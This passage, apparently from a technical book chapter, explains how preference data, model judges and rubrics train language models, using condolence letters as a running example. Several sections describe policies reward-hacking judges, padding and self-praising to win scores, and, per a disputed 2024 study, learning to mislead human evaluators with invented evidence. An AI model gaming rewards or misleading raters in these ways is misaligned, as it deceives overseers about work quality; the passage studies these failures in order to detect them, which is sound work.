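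The best evidence against the objection comes from Motwani and colleagues, because people judged the results. They preferred the staged model's writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. But the original was a small model with plenty of room to improve, and the people did not compare the staged version with one trained on a fixed rubric. The model judge in that experiment chose between two whole stories based on one quality, without scoring either against a checklist, so the result favours using criteria to direct comparisons more than adding up checklist verdicts.

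## Replacing human labels with model labels

At an assumed price of $20 each, 25,000 human comparisons cost $500,000. At one cent each, the same number from a model judge would cost $250 and could be ready within hours. The judge's preferences still need a source, and developers differ in how much human judgement they supply.

### Extending a small set of human labels

Skywork AI, a Chinese company, used people for only a small share of the labelling for the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. It gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Language models had produced many of the labels in such collections, and adding more of this data without checking it barely improved a reward model.

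The researchers cleaned the collection in two stages. The first covered about a million comparisons in eight rounds, and each round had four steps.

1. A language model describes each comparison: the kind of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is and what a good response needs. People correct a sample of these descriptions and decide which response is better. They can use search engines and chatbots but must make the decision themselves.
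2. The researchers train a reward model on labels from language models and test it on the labels from people.
3. A program searches the unchecked comparisons for ones similar to those the reward model found hard. It retrieves eight for every mistake and fewer for an unsure right answer. If the reward model gave the right response a 60% chance, the program retrieves four.
4. Several language models label the retrieved comparisons, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. The researchers combine repeated answers from each model, then combine the models.

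The second stage involved no people. The researchers kept a comparison if the first-stage reward model's preference matched the existing label, and otherwise left the decision to the language models. They also filtered the comparisons with another reward model, trained only on human-checked comparisons, which left about 26 million. They then reversed the labels on some of the 14 million rejected comparisons and trained on those too, which raised the largest Llama version's average on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

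This method keeps labels that match what a reward model already predicts. If most people in the first stage found the lighthouse letter hollow, the filter would tend to remove comparisons in which somebody preferred it, across millions of pairs.

### Written principles in place of labels

A developer can also write down what it wants and let a model apply it. Anthropic introduced this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced all human labels for harmfulness with a short list of principles. The model criticised and revised its own responses using the principles, then chose the better response in each pair, and these choices trained the reward model. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

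Anthropic wanted to find out whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, and to make the rules behind a model's behaviour easier to inspect. It also wanted an assistant that explains its objection to a harmful request instead of dodging it. Finally, it wanted to work faster by avoiding the need for new human labels whenever the objective changed. A buyer who changes its mind in week three can rewrite one sentence and have the model relabel everything, instead of discarding the early labels.

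However, a principle as short as "choose the more tactful letter" leaves nearly all the judging to the model. People write the principles, but the model's idea of tact comes from pretraining and earlier preference data.

Later developers have used short lists as one part of a judge's instructions. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, wrote three general standards for its 2025 model K2: relevance without padding, natural conversation, and a neutral tone without flattery. It also banned responses from opening with praise for the user or the question, and from explaining why they are good responses.

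### Drafts that compete with one another

Developers can go further and have a model compare the policy's own drafts during training, which *UniCreative* (2026) prefers to scoring each draft alone.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, worked this out in detail for Chinese writing tasks. (This Alibaba team is separate from the Jia and colleagues who studied LMArena votes.) Their judge and policy are separate models, both trained from Qwen3-32B-Base, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters.

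To train the judge, the researchers started with 30,000 writing comparisons and kept about 10,000 with a strong winner and a clear gap. For 1,000 of these, they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write criteria, a critique and two scores out of 10, once with the texts in each order. They fine-tuned the judge on the 500 pairs where Claude agreed with the recorded preference both times. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the judge scored the preferred text higher and −1 when it scored it lower. A lead of under two points earned only part of the reward. As in the multiple-choice experiment, the rewards still depended on somebody's taste.

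The policy then trained as follows.

1. It writes a group of responses to a prompt, say 16.
2. A program picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge compares each response with the reference.
4. A response that scores higher than the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. The update uses these numbers directly, without GRPO's averaging and division.
5. If the results are too one-sided, the program drops the prompt for that round.

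The random reference may be the best or worst draft in the group, a weakness that *Open Rubric System* shares. In the last step, the researchers therefore drop a prompt when the sum of the results, divided by the group size, is above 0.6 in either direction. Twelve wins and four losses give 0.5, so they keep the prompt, but they would drop it at thirteen wins and three losses, which give 0.625.

The reference improves with the policy because it always comes from the current group. Jia and colleagues had considered using the best response from an earlier round, but the policy soon surpassed it. *Writing-RL* (2025) tested fixed references for long-form writing and describes two problems with them. The policy beats a weak reference every time, and it hardly ever beats a strong one. Its results clearly support only the second problem. The score was 86.80 with references written by the policy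 itself and 86.98 with references written by the stronger Qwen-Plus, but 82.51 with a set of the best available references.

The next table compares Writing-Zero with the same starting model trained using ordinary GRPO and a conventional reward model. WritingBench is a public test, while the in-house scores come from a reward model that the researchers trained on human-annotated responses to their own test prompts.

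| Training | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Conventional reward model with GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise judge with random reference | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The 8.87 score is misleading. The researchers report that this policy had begun to write gibberish, which WritingBench still scored highly. Its responses were 45% longer than Writing-Zero's on average, and the passages justifying its own work were seven times as long.

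Human raters judged a second pair of policies, both trained from a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. On 166 prompts, they preferred the pairwise-trained policy to the starting model 47 times, preferred the starting model 13 times and called 106 ties. Against the policy trained with a conventional reward model, the pairwise-trained policy won 28, lost 18 and tied 120. Random choices on the 46 untied prompts would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. The pairwise method clearly improved the writing, but the human judgments are only weak evidence that it beats a conventional reward model.

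### Self-judging in the Kimi models

Moonshot's K2 "acts as its own critic" on tasks that no program can check, according to the Kimi website. Moonshot first trained K2 on public and in-house preference data so that it could judge responses. During reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several responses to each prompt, then ranked them by comparing pairs against the general standards, the two bans, and the criteria that Moonshot's staff had written for particular situations.

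Moonshot also kept training the critic on tasks with verifiable rewards, hoping that better judgement on maths and code would carry over to tasks such as writing. A model that gets better at spotting a broken proof may also get better at spotting a letter that ignores the request, but it is less obvious that it would get better at judging whether a letter is tactful.

K2 won 85.0% of its comparisons in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where a model was the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next best of the models Moonshot listed, won 72.8%. Human visitors to LMArena ranked K2 fifth overall in July 2025, but that ranking covers all kinds of requests. Moonshot published no experiment that removed only self-judging from K2's training, so neither result shows how much self-judging contributed.

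In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot extends model-based rewards from chat to coding, search and documents, and also checks the result wherever a task has a verifiable one. It uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't adapt to the quirks of a single one. Moonshot has since published *Kimi K3* (2026), a report on a successor with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Whether to update a self-judge during training is unsettled. *RLSR* (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model grade its own solutions to integration problems. Its score on a set from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, rose to 43%, then levelled off. The researchers attribute the plateau to the frozen judge, but they didn't test an updated one. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, updates the judge only periodically. *What Is Missing* (2026) warns that if the judge is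 updated constantly, it gets worse whenever the policy does, and the training target changes at every step. Progress under a frozen judge doesn't always level off quickly, since the stories in Motwani and colleagues' experiment were still improving after 1,000 steps.

### Swapping drafts A and B

Model judges make some predictable errors that a developer can measure. The simplest come from the order in which a judge reads the drafts. Suppose a judge would otherwise score draft letter A 7.0 and draft letter B 6.5, but adds 0.8 to whichever it reads first. When it reads B first, it will prefer B by 7.3 to 7.0.

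| Order | Score for A | Score for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 7.8 | 6.5 | A |
| B first | 7.0 | 7.3 | B |
| Average of both | 7.4 | 6.9 | A |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time in the Writing-Zero data. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a judge that ignored order would have chosen the first text once per pair, or half the time. To reach 60%, the judge must have chosen the first text in both orders on at least 20% of the pairs.

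The bias can also favour the second position. After fine-tuning on balanced examples, Alibaba's judge favoured the second text, and reinforcement learning then brought the rate at which it chose that text close to 50%. Skywork randomised the order, which keeps the bias from accumulating on one side but leaves each label as noisy as before. Judging both orders takes twice as many judgments and gives a better label. A developer can average the scores, as in the table, or count a changed verdict as a tie. Averaging works only if the bonus for going first is the same for both letters.

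Developers can measure a judge's length bias with the same padding test they use on reward models. Moonshot sets a token limit for each type of task, and cuts off and penalises responses that exceed it. Its ban on self-justification targets a kind of padding that Alibaba's researchers found, self-praise at the end of a response.

A developer can measure a judge's bias toward its own style by collecting pairs in which one response comes from the judge's own model family and comparing the judge's choices with people's. If people choose that response in 50 of 100 pairs and the judge chooses it in 65, the estimated bias is 15 percentage points. Skywork combined labels from several models to reduce the influence of any one model's preferences. This helps less when the models share preferences, and Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies give very similar answers to open-ended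 prompts. A model that judges only its own drafts can't favor them over another model's, but it may not notice that all 16 drafts use the same river metaphor.

Confidence is harder to separate from quality. One test compares the scores of the same correct answer written plainly and with an honest doubt. Another pairs a hesitant right answer with a confident wrong one. Moonshot's standards discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear answer, and the company acknowledges that K2 may overstate its certainty as a result. In the letters, draft B calls Ruth's father a steadfast lighthouse and adds "Yours was surely such a man", which Tom can't know, while draft A admits that Tom never met him. A judge that favours confidence would wrongly reward draft B's claim. The usual correction is a separate check on factual claims, and Moonshot trained a model to find sentences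 with claims that the provided material doesn't support.

### Human labels against model labels

Skywork and Alibaba both tested the labels directly. Neither ran the cleanest comparison, which would be to train two identical policies on the same pairs, one with human labels and one with model labels, and have readers judge the results.

Skywork started with a reward model trained on a small, clean set and added more comparisons, filtered in different ways. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Including similar human-labelled examples in the models' prompts added 0.9 points.

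A separate experiment looked at what made the human labels good. Raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, less than the differences of up to 0.6 points between the researchers' data sets. The gain rose to 1.1 points when raters also had the model-written descriptions, and to 3.2 when they had search engines, chatbots and code execution as well. So people working with tools beat models working alone. But tools that help raters check dates and run programs do much less to help them decide whether a letter is kind.

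The gains from Skywork's full method were also larger on questions with right answers. The PPE benchmark has one part based on real users' preferences and another in which one response is plainly correct.

| Scorer | Users' preferences | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 67.7 | 67.1 |
| Earlier Skywork reward model, 8B | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, 26 million pairs | 77.3 | 83.4 |
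| The same, with reversed rejects added | 79.8 | 87.2 |

Both 8-billion-parameter models started from Llama 3.1, and the new data raised the correctness score by 21 points and the preference score by 15. The preference score may be near the limit set by disagreement among users, so the smaller gain doesn't by itself show that the labels were worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also cites research in which extra data kept improving reward models on objective preferences but not on subjective ones.

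Alibaba's comparison shows a sharper split. The three scorers below learned from different amounts of preference data. The writing columns measure agreement with recorded preferences, and RewardBench covers a mix of chat, safety and reasoning.

| Scorer | Creative and workplace writing | Everyday messages | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge | 53.0 | 46.8 | 84.2 |
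| Pairwise judge, about 10,000 writing pairs | 57.5 | 54.8 | 87.4 |
| Conventional reward model, 200,000 pairs | 64.7 | 62.8 | 92.9 |

As a judge, Claude was right 84% of the time on RewardBench but no better than chance on Chinese writing, which included messages to friends. Newer judges may do better, and results may differ in other languages, but LitBench found a similar pattern. There, a small model trained on readers' votes predicted story preferences better than much larger judges that had only a prompt. In medicine, where doctors can settle most points with evidence, Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written rubrics trained a policy about as well as physicians' rubrics did.

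The pairwise judge was less accurate than the conventional reward model on every test in the table, yet the policy trained with it did better on Alibaba's in-house test. Accuracy on finished pairs is apparently not enough to make a judge good for training, and one that is harder to exploit may be more useful. The two runs also used different update rules, which may explain part of the difference.

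### Choosing who judges

Model labels are enough when all informed readers would agree on what counts as a mistake and the judge has something to check against, such as a reference answer, a source document or a specific criterion. For example, a model can judge whether a letter offers a definite kind of help, or do a first pass that only discards letters with the wrong name or a missing ending.

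When a task depends on taste but ordinary readers can represent the audience, as with short stories or marketing copy, developers still need to check the judge against a sample of human judgements. A developer could have two people judge each of 400 pairs, then compare how often they agree with each other with how often the judge agrees with one of them. If the people agree on 73% of pairs and the judge matches a person on 71%, the gap is within the sample's margin of error of about four points, so the judge is about as useful as another rater. If it matches on 60%, the developer shouldn't train on its labels. The 800 human judgements would cost $16,000 at $20 each. Subjective prompts need a separate check, since Claude's 84% on RewardBench would have hidden its 47% on everyday messages. The developer should also repeat the check when the policy's style changes.

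Some responses succeed only if they have the right effect on a particular kind of reader, and neither a model nor a general rater can observe that effect. *S3Gym* (2026) had models score their own moves in games and found the scores less reliable when the reward depended on hidden rules or an opponent's strategy than when the result was immediately visible. Ruth's reaction to a letter is hidden in much the same way. For condolence letters, the first labels should come from people who have lost a parent. A model could then use their choices to label more drafts, as in Skywork's method, and a new group of bereaved readers could check each round.

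## Checking whether a higher reward means better work

The reward almost always rises during training, but it is a proxy for quality, so it can rise while the policy's letters get no better. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing better work.

### Why a proxy fails under pressure

Suppose a reward model's score for a letter is the letter's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary equally from letter to letter. A letter that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, because some letters score highly through lucky errors. In general, the real share of the lead is

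Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Errors like these waste some of the training but don't make letters worse, because expected quality still rises with the score. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that true quality eventually falls, so another kind of error must be involved.

Reward can rise without the work improving, and one likely cause is that the policy drifts towards kinds of responses that no rater has seen. If raters preferred the warmer of two competent letters, the reward model may still add points for a tenth warm phrase, although no rater saw a letter with ten.

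### The 2022 curves

Measuring this decline with human raters would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against a small reward model and measured "true" reward with the large one.

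In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The researchers measured how far this moves the policy from its starting point with the KL divergence. This is the average, over the responses the new policy gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between their new and starting probabilities. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is its square root, and the starting policy's average reward is zero, true reward follows

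*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly errors cancel it. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, true reward peaks at 1.25 when *d* = α/(2β) = 2.5, then falls back to zero at *d* = 5.

| Responses sampled | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The values of α and β are only illustrative, but the formula has been tested. The researchers chose it using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

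Reinforcement learning follows a different curve:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, true reward peaks at about *d* = 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4. The two methods need separate values of α and β. *d* can't be used to compare them, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for a similar gain. The formula also fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

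Larger reward models and more comparisons raised true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but did not exploit the reward model more. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point worked like stopping early, because true reward at a given distance was the same with or without the penalty. This last result may depend on the experimental settings.

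The large reward model also never chose the response it had scored lower, so the experiment had none of the disagreement that human raters show over letters.

Training on pairs directly, as DPO does, has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to such methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. The formula worked well there too, and correcting for length during training did not remove the decline in quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find a formula for its effect. A developer therefore can't use their curves to calculate how far it is safe to train on, say, 25,000 comparisons.

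### Weak and strong judges in rubric training

Scale AI ran the most detailed test of this problem with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in their experiments.

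A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its grades were never used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel, medicine and science | Rejected new credits, medicine | Rejected new credits, science |
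|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% and 76% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% and 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's grades levelled off. In medicine, the share of rejected credits also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't limited to small models.

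The 65% covers only new credits, not everything the judge had marked as met. Once a policy has learned the easy criteria, fewer real gains remain, so mistaken credits could make up a larger share of the new ones even if the policy got no better at fooling the judge. The panel also makes mistakes. When medical and science experts graded a separate set of responses, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with them about as well as the panel members did. Some of the 15–21% may therefore be the panel's errors, although requiring all three members to reject a credit makes that less likely.

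The researchers sorted 53,447 mistaken credits into three kinds of error, which were about equally common. The condolence rubric could produce all of them.

- **Part of a criterion counts as the whole.** The rubric asks the letter to say that Ruth's father has died and that Tom is sorry. The judge gives credit to a letter that says only that Tom is sorry.
- **The judge fills in something unstated.** The letter says "take all the time you need", and the judge infers that Ruth needn't reply.
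- **The right topic counts as the right content.** The rubric asks for a specific kind of help, and the judge accepts "we are all here for you".

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same. A stronger judge therefore reduces the errors, and rubric writers can help by splitting compound criteria. GPT-5.4 wrote the error descriptions that the researchers sorted into categories, so the categories reflect one model's account of what went wrong.

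The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | Score with weak judge (%) | Score with strong judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 250 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 400 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Under the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The paper's text gives the loss as a quarter, which doesn't match its table of scores. Both final policies still beat the original model on HealthBench.

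### When judges disagree about the same answers

HealthBench is a set of rubrics, so a higher score may only mean that the policy got better at meeting rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the panel compare the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the original model, with and without the rubrics. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

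The panel members who worked without rubrics also scored each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers think the rubrics encouraged this, because 90% of their weight rewarded responses for containing something and 9% for avoiding something. Listing facts that an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be bloated or wrong. They describe the evidence for this explanation as correlational, since they did not retrain the policy on rebalanced rubrics.

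The 78.4% also depends on the instructions for judging, because the researchers told the panel to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. The comparison involved no human readers, and the researchers ran each training set-up only once. On HealthBench's own prompts, where rubrics put more weight on avoiding faults, overall quality fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

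### Planting a bias on purpose

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias. In their experiments, run independently of Scale AI, one judge graded each response against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise.

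In the experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health advice. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations, starting between steps 68 and 478. It found a bonus sooner when good responses already tended to contain the rewarded feature. By that reasoning, a model would discover a judge's preference for warm phrases early, because warm phrases often appear in good letters.

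The damage was clear on tests close to the training task. Health training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. General tests were less reliable. Among the models trained to follow instructions, the one rewarded for self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, above both the original model (10.3) and the model trained without a bonus (8.5). The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's model judge gives higher scores for some of the same tricks.

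A bonus of 0.5 is large and easy to earn, so the experiment doesn't show how often training would exploit a subtler bias. The judge without the bonus was also a language model with its own biases. Because the researchers could estimate when the exploitation began, they used the runs to test an AI agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs.

### Changing the rubric during and before training

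A policy can exploit a fixed rubric because the same trick raises its reward at every step. If a judge accepts any answer that opens with a bulleted summary as "well organised", the policy will learn to open every answer that way. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Rubric Dropout* by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them.

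Suppose one letter leads its group only because it meets one heavily weighted criterion, and another leads because it meets five. Dropping a single criterion can erase the first letter's lead but not the second's. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for responses that rely on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't proved that it explains their results.

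They trained Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and graded the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Half of criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

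Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak, so a developer who stopped at the peak would have gained little from dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine did worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most also did worse than using the unmodified rubric.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a group removes the requirement half the time, and this version scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher in the reported comparisons.

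However, most set-ups had only one run. The researchers ran 50% dropout twice with the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. The two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the full rubric, so differences of one or two points elsewhere may be chance. The lead author and several co-authors work at Scale AI, so the experiments don't independently confirm the company's earlier results.

Developers can also test a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model tries to write a poor answer that meets every criterion, and another revises the rubric to catch it. The cold, memo-like condolence letter that met all six criteria is an example of such an answer. On nine sets of comparisons, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the strongest alternative. They also gave the best training results in 13 of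 15 tests. Most of the nine sets cover knowledge, maths, code and safety, so they provide little evidence on whether a repaired rubric would recognise a moving letter.

### Making wrong answers more convincing

Human judges can be fooled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on tasks with known answers, to count how often people accepted a wrong one. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. To judge the results, the researchers recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes per program.

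| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training, the models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

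These results no longer look secure. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original code and reported major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, and may explain much of the result. When they corrected one experiment, they found no support for the original claims.

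One failed rerun doesn't settle the other experiments. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also accept, in the version on ICLR Blogposts, that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. The percentages in the table are still poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. But ChatGPT's flattering update won approval in A/B tests, which suggests that the risk the percentages were meant to measure remains plausible.

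Wen and colleagues could detect wrong verdicts only because their tasks had answer keys. Letters have no answer key, so if a policy learns to write ones that impress readers for a minute but seem insincere afterwards, developers need other checks to detect it.

### A checking procedure

A developer should choose the checks and the stopping rule before training starts, because it is tempting to relax them once the reward is rising. Suppose the developer is training a policy to write letters. The developer keeps 300 prompts out of training, saves the original model's letters for those prompts, and saves a copy of the policy every 50 steps. The developer then runs the following checks.

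**1. A held-out judge from another model family should compare the policy's new letter with the original model's at each check.** It judges each pair in both orders, with and without the rubric. The 1,200 judgements would cost $240 at 20 cents each. The judge must not supply any rewards, and the prompt without the rubric shouldn't hint that shorter or longer letters are better. Using a different model family reduces shared biases but doesn't remove them.

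The trend in a judge's scores matters more than their level. A judge that is always generous raises every score by the same amount, so its generosity alone can't make one judge's scores fall while another's rise.

**2. Run blind tests with the intended readers.** For condolence letters, these are people who have lost a parent and supplied none of the training data. Each reader sees two letters in random order without knowing which model wrote them. With 200 pairs and one reader per pair, the margin of error is about seven points, so a win rate of 60% is good evidence of improvement but 54% is not. At $20 a judgement this costs $4,000, so the developer might test only the two or three most promising versions. Readers should have as much time as they want, and asking some of them again a week later would show whether their preference lasted.

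**3. Comparing letters of similar length.** The developer can have each model write eight letters per prompt, then compare the two letters, one from each model, that are closest in length. If the trained policy wins 62% of ordinary pairs but only 51% of matched ones, most of its lead came from length. Letters picked this way may not be typical of either model, so this test should supplement the ordinary comparison. A lack of close pairs is also a warning. In Yang and colleagues' science run with the full rubric, every late response hit the length limit.

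**4. Measure diversity.** The policy writes 16 letters for each of 100 prompts, and a program measures how similar the letters are in meaning, as Jiang and colleagues did for open-ended prompts. A second program can count how many letters share an opening line. Developers can also track entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's next token is. Late in the science runs, entropy averaged 0.295 with the full rubric and 0.347 with dropout. Some loss of variety is harmless, because a policy also becomes more predictable when it stops making mistakes, so someone should read a sample before deciding whether a drop is a problem.

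**5. Training should stop when the held-out judge's scores stop improving.** One workable rule is to stop after three consecutive checks without a new best score and return to the best saved version. On the HealthBench scores above, this rule would have stopped the weak-judge run at step 350 and restored the version from step 200. The strong-judge run would have continued to the end, and the developer would have kept the version from step 350. As with the arena variants, the developer should then retest the chosen version on new prompts.

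The training reward can't show whether the work is getting better. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it peaked at the last check or the one before. They propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less likely those answers would be without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. Within each run, the gap followed the panel's grades closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of theirs. But it only measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect a bad rubric.

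When the checks disagree, the pattern points to a likely cause.

| Result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's scores rise, but the held-out judge's scores on the same rubric don't | The policy is exploiting the judge's errors | Use a stronger judge and split compound criteria |
| Held-out judge prefers the new letters with the rubric but not without it | The rubric leaves out faults that matter | Add criteria for those faults and test the rubric with poor letters |
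| Both versions of the held-out judge prefer the new letters, but readers don't | The models share a taste that the readers lack | Collect comparisons from the intended readers |
| The lead disappears at equal length | The reward favours long letters | Balance the training pairs or limit length |
| Letters become much more alike | The policy has settled on a template | Return to an earlier version, or try dropout |

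If readers and model judges disagree about which letters are better, the developer should go with the readers.

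## Who controls preference data and how others obtain it

People's judgements of model responses are expensive to collect, and whoever pays for them usually keeps them. The table shows who holds what.

| Holder | What it holds | Who else can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their users' votes and chats, the comparisons they buy, labels from their own staff | Almost nobody, apart from vendors working on a project |
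| Data vendors | Raters, records of their work, and customers' instructions, rubrics and draft responses | Other customers can hire the same raters |
| Arena | Visitors' requests and votes | Everyone gets the published part, and some developers get more |
| Publishers of open datasets, such as Nvidia | Prompts, responses and labels | Anyone |

A rival can hire the raters who judged OpenAI's letters last month, but it can't ask ChatGPT's users what they think of its own.

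### Why so little is public

Vendors' standard contracts are one reason some preference data stays private. Lambert reports that they often forbid buyers to publish the data they buy, usually in the fine print. Under such terms, a developer that bought 25,000 comparisons of condolence letters could train on them but not publish them.

Buyers can negotiate better terms. For example, Nvidia published the HelpSteer3 data, which used raters supplied by Scale AI and Translated. But Nvidia is a large, well-known customer, and a newcomer has less bargaining power.

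Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model (one that anyone can download) had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases but doesn't explain why they fall short, though Nvidia described HelpSteer3's raters, guidelines and filters. One likely gap is that the responses came from a mix of models, so the dataset doesn't show how people judged one open model while Nvidia trained it.

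A collection the size of HelpSteer3 probably costs millions of dollars, and a company that publishes one gives it to its competitors. Lambert adds that few organisations have the staff and expertise to make full use of human data, so many new projects rely on model judgements or ready-made reward models instead.

Votes from users are even harder to publish because they are attached to private conversations. Tom may have let a company train on his chat about Ruth's father, but that doesn't give it permission to post the chat online.

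### What developers spend

Published estimates of spending on training data differ widely. *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, gives the lowest, roughly $7 billion a year across all vendors, not counting developers' internal work. Gold quotes an estimate from PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private companies, that the industry is worth at least $17 billion. Sean Cai, who writes about the market for training data, gave the highest figure, $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each lab, in a conference talk written up as AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026).

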